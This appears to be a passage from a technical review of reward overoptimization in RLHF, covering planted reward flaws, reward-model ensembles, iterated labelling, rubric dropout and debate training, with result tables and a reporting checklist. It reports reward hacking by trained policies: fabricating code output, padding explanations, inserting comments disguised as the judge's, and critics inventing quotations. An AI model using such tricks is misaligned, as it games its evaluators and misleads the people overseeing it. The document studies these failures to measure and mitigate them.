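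*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) deliberately introduced checker errors into training on decimal arithmetic. In some runs, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the policy learned to begin with that word but mostly kept its correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off below that of normal training. When the keyword was "python", the policy learned to write code and make up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The outcome thus depended on the behaviour that came with the keyword. In other runs, the checker rejected correct answers written in a certain format, which only slowed training.

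Arunkumar and colleagues applied the method to explanations. Their task came from access-control systems, in which a list of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision. A model explained a decision in a few sentences, and the true reward measured whether the explanation cited the features that mattered and no others.

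The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 150 steps with the exact reward and with seven kinds of degraded reward. The table shows six of these eight rewards. The starting true reward on new rules was 0.731. Where two figures appear, they come from two seeds.

| Training reward | What it gets wrong | Final true reward | Features cited, start → end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
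| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features, by another formula | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons altogether | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Random errors | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 |

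The sufficiency reward checks only whether the cited features are enough to force the decision. Citing every feature always passes, so the policy learned to cite unnecessary ones. In the first run, the proxy ended at 0.940 while true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. That fall is only about 2.4 standard errors, but policies trained on the exact reward averaged 0.871, so the flaw lowered final true reward by about 0.20 relative to those policies.

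Random errors lowered true reward by nearly as much, so the evidence for the cause is the number of cited features, not the size of the fall. This number clearly increased under the two rewards that ignored irrelevant features, and the team had predicted the increase for one of them, sufficiency, before running it. Explanations became shorter in those runs, so an experimenter who monitored only length would have missed the extra features.

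With the outcome-only reward, every explanation soon received the maximum score. Because the rewards did not differ, the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

Using a proxy with outdated rules did no measurable harm, even though it scored explanations more than 0.3 below their true reward. Like Wahi's constant error, the missing rule changed the scores but left most of the ranking unchanged.

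The team repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten runs with different software and settings. The flaw reduced true reward relative to the control in all ten, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the loss was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations the team tested accounted for the difference. The experiments show that this flaw causes padding, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much it reduces true reward.

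Planted flaws may also be simpler than the flaws in a real reward model. An experimenter can use them to learn what effects a particular flaw has, then look for the same effects in a policy trained against a natural proxy.

### A reporting checklist

1. Report the result of every seed, including runs that collapsed, and explain any exclusions. With two seeds, a 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the mean. With five, it extends 2.8.
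2. Give intervals for the difference between the proxy-trained and gold-trained runs, and say whether they account for variation between prompts, between seeds or both.
3. Before training, save a dated plan that names the main outcome, the checkpoints, the thresholds and the result that would count against the hypothesis. List every later change. Wang's plan predicted no detectable gain for the larger policy in the gold-reward control, and the preprint reports that this was wrong.
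4. State the decoding method, parser and length limit, with the share of answers that the parser could not read or the limit cut off.
5. Publish randomly chosen answers from the start, the peak and the end of training, with their proxy and gold scores. Label any examples picked by hand.

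## Testing a remedy

Experiments that test a remedy for overoptimization need the controls from the previous section. They also need to compare runs that use the remedy with ordinary runs at equal KL divergence, not only at the end of training, because a remedy that only slows training can seem to prevent the decline. Tests of KL penalties need the same comparison.

### Requirements for a fair test

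Early stopping and a tuned KL penalty are the natural baselines for testing a remedy, because a developer can apply either to an existing reward model. An unrestrained run that has already collapsed, as in the chi-squared experiment described earlier, is too weak a baseline.

The baseline needs as much tuning as the remedy. In that same experiment, the KL-penalized runs had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds. If an experimenter tried ten equally good settings of a new method, with one run each, the best would beat the average by about 0.4 through luck alone, which is three times the measured difference between the chi-squared and KL penalties.

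Experimenters should report gold reward both at the peak and at the end of each run. A higher peak means the remedy gets better answers out of the proxy, while a higher end point means it limits the damage when nobody knows where the peak is. The baseline has to run long enough for its gold reward to fall, or there is no decline for the remedy to prevent.

The remedy and the baseline should also have the same labeling and computing budgets. An ensemble of five reward models should be compared with a single model that has five times as many parameters. A method that collects new labels every round should be compared with a reward model that had just as many labels from the start. Finally, the evaluator should not be used as part of the remedy.

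### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble can help if its members make different mistakes, because an answer that fools one of them should then not fool the rest. With k reward models R₁ to R_k, there are three common ways to combine the scores:

- mean: the average of the k scores
- worst case: the lowest of the k scores
- variance-penalized: the average minus c times the variance of the k scores

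Here is an invented example with three reward models and c = 0.5.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Bad, fools one model | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Bad, fools all three | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The other two rules rank it below the good one. All three rules rank the third answer first because the reward models all give it similar, mistakenly high scores.

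The scores need a common zero point and scale before anyone combines them. The Bradley-Terry loss would not change if model 3 scored every answer three points lower, but the worst-case rule would then always use model 3's score. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the same c would penalize disagreement twice as heavily relative to the mean.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the three rules in a small version of Gao and colleagues' setup. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model was a public 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, all trained on the same 46,000 comparisons and differing only in random seed. In half the experiments, the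 team flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats, gold reward never declined when using the worst-case or variance-penalized rule, but it did decline with the mean rule when the labels were noisy. For the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules ended with higher gold reward than the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the gold scale has its zero. They also compare rewards at the end of the run, so they include any decline in the single models' gold reward after its peak.

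With PPO and no KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalized rules reduced the decline in gold reward but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 removed it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to avoid a decline, and that penalty lowered gold reward considerably. At every penalty tested, the two rules did at least as well as a single reward model. This comparison is better than those in many later studies because the baseline was tested at a range of penalties.

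With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5 times during training under the mean rule, but by only 20% under the variance penalty. The mean rule evidently failed because it let the policy move towards answers that some members overrated.

Coste and colleagues argue that an ensemble takes less compute than a larger reward model, which would need its own pretraining. That argument is weaker now that developers release families of pretrained models in many sizes. But the ensembles still helped when the proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

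Random label errors are an easier test for an ensemble than the consistent biases of human raters, which every member would learn from the shared labels. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and those whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed. But with both methods, some kinds of reward hacking remained even with separate pretraining, because all the members made similar errors. The Pythia experiments used the weaker kind of ensemble, in which only the fine-tuning seed differed.

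Both studies are now mostly of historical interest. Researchers have since looked for ensembles that need less compute or have more varied members, and *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several approaches. Some give one shared network several output layers. Others train a separate small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) for each member, which was more effective against reward hacking in one comparison. Another approach averages the members' parameters into a single model that takes no more compute to run than one reward model. Mixture-of-experts reward models send each answer to specialized parts of one network. These methods reduce the compute needed, but they don't help with an error that every member has learned from the same labels.

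### Fresh labels between rounds

New comparisons can correct errors that an ensemble cannot, as long as the labels are right. In iterated RLHF, developers collect preferences on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022 because their reward models had seen too few high-scoring answers.

As described earlier, Gao and colleagues predict that k rounds add βd log k to the final gold reward, provided that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. The prediction follows from their reinforcement learning formula. If each round covers a distance of d/k, it gains

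(d/k) · [α − β log(d/k)],

and k such rounds together gain

d(α − β log d + β log k).

The prediction implies diminishing returns. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, the third round adds 0.41βd, and the fourth adds 0.29βd.

Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The gold model was the 7-billion-parameter reward model that Coste's team used, and the policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy, and ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty of 0.0001. Most results come from eight seeds.

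In the first round, gold reward dropped below its zero point once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. The best procedure trained each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the policy from the reference policy every time. By the fourth round, the policy's gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Improvements flattened after three rounds, and slight overoptimization remained with every procedure. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores also drifted apart again at high KL divergence.

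Diminishing returns fit the prediction but support it only weakly, because the best procedure breaks both of the prediction's assumptions. It restarts the policy each time, so distances do not add up, and any improvement has to come from a better proxy, which means that α or β has changed.

The procedure closest to the one in the prediction starts each round from the previous round's policy. After a second bout of overoptimization, the policy could not recover, and average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. The team attributes this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. The length of the rounds may also have mattered. According to the formula, a round that runs far enough past its peak ends with a loss, so four such rounds would add up to a larger loss. A proper test of the prediction would stop each round before its peak and keep the total distance fixed.

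More labels explain only part of the improvement. When each new proxy learned only from the latest 1,000 instructions, the fourth round still did much better than the first, even though their training sets were the same size. Using all the comparisons did better still, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. An experimenter could isolate the effect of fresh labels by comparing four rounds of labels with one batch of the same total size, collected on the reference policy's answers before training.

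The team also tried ensembles of the proxies from successive rounds. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging their scores or their parameters did not clearly improve on using the newest proxy alone. With 160 million parameters, the mean and worst-case ensembles came close to the results from pooling all the data. Kirk is an author of both this study and the earlier ensemble study, and the two share a gold model, so these results are not a fully independent check on the earlier ones.

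Using a synthetic gold model may also make this remedy look more effective than it would be with human raters, because the gold model labels an overoptimized policy's answers as reliably as any others. People may label them less reliably. In the experiment on misleading answers described earlier, raters approved more wrong answers after training. If this happened between rounds, fresh labels would train the next proxy to reward the misleading answers.

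### Staying within the proxy's range

A developer can keep the policy's answers within the range that the proxy's training data already covers, instead of extending the data to cover new answers. A KL penalty does this only indirectly, because it measures distance from the reference policy. The same distance may take the policy outside that range in one direction but not in another.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, train the reward model to do two jobs. It scores answers as usual, and it also predicts the next token in the preference data. Call that prediction b(a | s), the probability that token a follows the text s. A token has support if its probability is above zero. In reinforcement learning, the value function then becomes

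- the usual estimate of future reward, if b(a | s) > 0;
- the lowest possible value, otherwise.

The policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens. Dai and colleagues prove that once the policy uses only supported tokens, those tokens have the same values as in ordinary training. The policy can therefore move a long way from the reference policy without a penalty, as long as it writes text that could have come from the preference data. In practice, the method needs a cut-off for which tokens count as supported, because a language model gives almost every token a probability slightly above zero.

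To check the idea, the team collected answers from throughout a training run and paired each with the initial policy's answer to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the collected answer contained only supported tokens, about the same as on its test set. When the collected answer contained an unsupported token, agreement dropped to 58.1%. Such answers became more common as training continued.

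Some of this difference may arise because unsupported answers come disproportionately from late in training, when the policy has had more time to find answers that the proxy overrates. Comparing supported and unsupported answers from the same saved policy would control for this.

The team again used a model as the gold reward, and reports that its method prevented overoptimization better than the baselines, which included KL penalties at several coefficients. That is the right comparison, since the team's main claim is that no single KL coefficient suits every direction.

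The method cannot correct errors inside the proxy's range. In the three-answer example from the first section, the reference policy gives the bad answer once in fifty draws. Any sizeable preference dataset drawn from that policy would contain the bad answer, so its tokens would have support and the policy could still learn to give that answer every time. The same applies to a false statement in ordinary prose, because every token in it is a plausible continuation.

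### Changing the reward at every step

A policy trained on a fixed reward can exploit the same flaw at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to disrupt this when the reward comes from a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, such as "mentions the usual age range" or "is well organized". An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets. The method ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. The answers that GRPO compares are all scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

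The team trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, using GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate benchmark that had its own rubrics. The policy, training judge and gold judge came from three different developers.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score on the medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 points to as much as 44. The table gives each run's best gold score, followed by its average gold score over steps 400 to 600.

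| Benchmark and model size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2 → 28.2 | 30.9 → 29.2 | 31.5 → 30.1 |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9 → 23.2 | 28.0 → 23.9 | 28.8 → 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8 → 16.3 | 20.1 → 18.0 | 19.8 → 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 → 50.4 | 69.4 → 56.8 | 69.8 → 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 → 41.6 | 62.6 → 47.0 | 63.4 → 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 → 34.4 | 53.6 → 36.8 | 52.3 → 37.8 |

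Dropout mostly slowed the decline. The peaks were similar with and without it, and early stopping would have worked much better. On the science benchmark, the largest model peaked at 67.5% without dropout, ten points above the average late in training with 50% dropout. Picking the best of 30 readings inflates a peak somewhat, but not by ten points. However, early stopping requires gold scores during training, and the gold judge cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Dropout requires neither gold scores nor extra calls to the judge.

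Most of these results come from a single run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, which the team ran twice. One run averaged 26.2% late in training, three points above the baseline, and the other averaged 23.1%, just below it. A difference of three points or less in the table could therefore be chance. The gains of six and seven points for the largest model on the science benchmark are more convincing.

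The same pair of runs weakens the evidence for a refinement called Block Dropout. Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, and if the training reward drops each of two duplicates independently half the time, it drops both only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. It did better than ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, including a lead of 2.8 points for the 4-billion-parameter medical model. But that 2.8-point lead comes from the second run of each method. In the first runs, Block Dropout was 1.1 points behind.

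Answer length may explain part of the decline on the science benchmark. Late in training, every answer from the largest model without dropout reached the length limit, so the gold judge may have scored some of them lower for being cut off.

A breakdown by criterion supports the claim that dropout reduced exploitation. At step 600 on the science prompts, the training judge accepted about the same share of criteria with 50% dropout (88.3%) as without it (89.5%). But the share that it accepted and the gold judge rejected was 34.7% with dropout and 43.4% without. The team reports no comparison with a tuned KL penalty, so the experiments don't show whether a penalty would have slowed the decline as much.

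### Adding a critic

A judge may miss a mistake until someone points it out. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play two roles: a generator that solved a mathematics problem and a critic that argued the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge. It read the solution and the critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the generator, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The baseline had no critic, so the judge saw only the solution.

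An exact checker supplied the gold reward and played no part in training, except in a third set of runs that optimized correctness directly.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed close to its peak |
| Exact checker | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the exact checker. It also kept the correlation between the judge's verdicts and correctness near its starting level, whereas without a critic the correlation steadily declined.

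The baseline policy learned crude tricks, such as writing comments made to look as if the judge had written them. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's written evaluations also became less careful and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the generator did not develop the same tricks, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

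Slower training could account for part of the lasting accuracy. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems. The debate policy may therefore have changed less than the baseline after the same number of steps. Slower training is a weaker explanation for the higher peak, since a slower run along the same curve would reach the same peak. But a lower learning rate can also produce a better model, so a fair test would include a longer baseline run at the lower rate. The main experiments do not vary a KL penalty either.

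The critic can also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs, it wrote longer and longer criticisms, which the judge tended to believe, and won on almost every problem, so the team had to limit each criticism to between 50 and 150 words. Against a judge that could not reason before answering, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply made that judge more reliable and raised accuracy, though the replies relied on capital letters and accusations.

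Kenton and colleagues describe a less favourable result from a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained a Qwen3 model on an easier set of mathematics problems. The generator again became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, so reward hacking got worse. Kenton's team attributes the difference partly to the easier problems, most of which the model could already solve. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by changing only the difficulty.

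The DeepMind team also reports remedies that failed. Showing the judge two solutions at once led to faster reward hacking than the baseline, because the judge favored solutions for reasons besides correctness. When numbered steps were required, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Using a critic that did not learn alongside the generator worked no better than using none.

### Comparing the evidence

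| Remedy | Source of gold reward | KL penalties in the comparison | Main reported benefit | Evidence from other teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | Reward model | Several | Little or no decline with cautious rules | A second team found that shared errors remain |
| Fresh labels | Reward model | One, very weak | Higher gold reward for three rounds | Common in industry, but with few controlled tests |
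| Behavior-supported regularization | Gold model | Several | Less overoptimization than the baselines | None here |
| Rubric Dropout | LLM judge from another developer | None reported | Slower decline from a similar peak | None here |
| Debate | Exact checker | Not varied | Higher peak and little decline | A second team saw better accuracy but more hacking |

Debate has the most trustworthy gold reward, because an answer checker marks a wrong number as wrong however persuasive the policy's argument is. But the evidence covers only one kind of problem, and debate is meant for tasks that have no checker. Ensembles have the broadest support, and different teams have found that they reduce overoptimization without eliminating it. Rubric Dropout and behavior-supported regularization have so far been tested only by their developers, so a replication with several seeds would be more useful than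 a new variant of either.

Except for debate, all of these remedies were judged by another model, and none of the figures comes from people reading the optimized answers. This matters most for ensembles, fresh labels and behavior-supported regularization because they depend on preference labels, which are correct by definition when a synthetic gold model supplies them. Their benefit is likely to be smaller with human labels.
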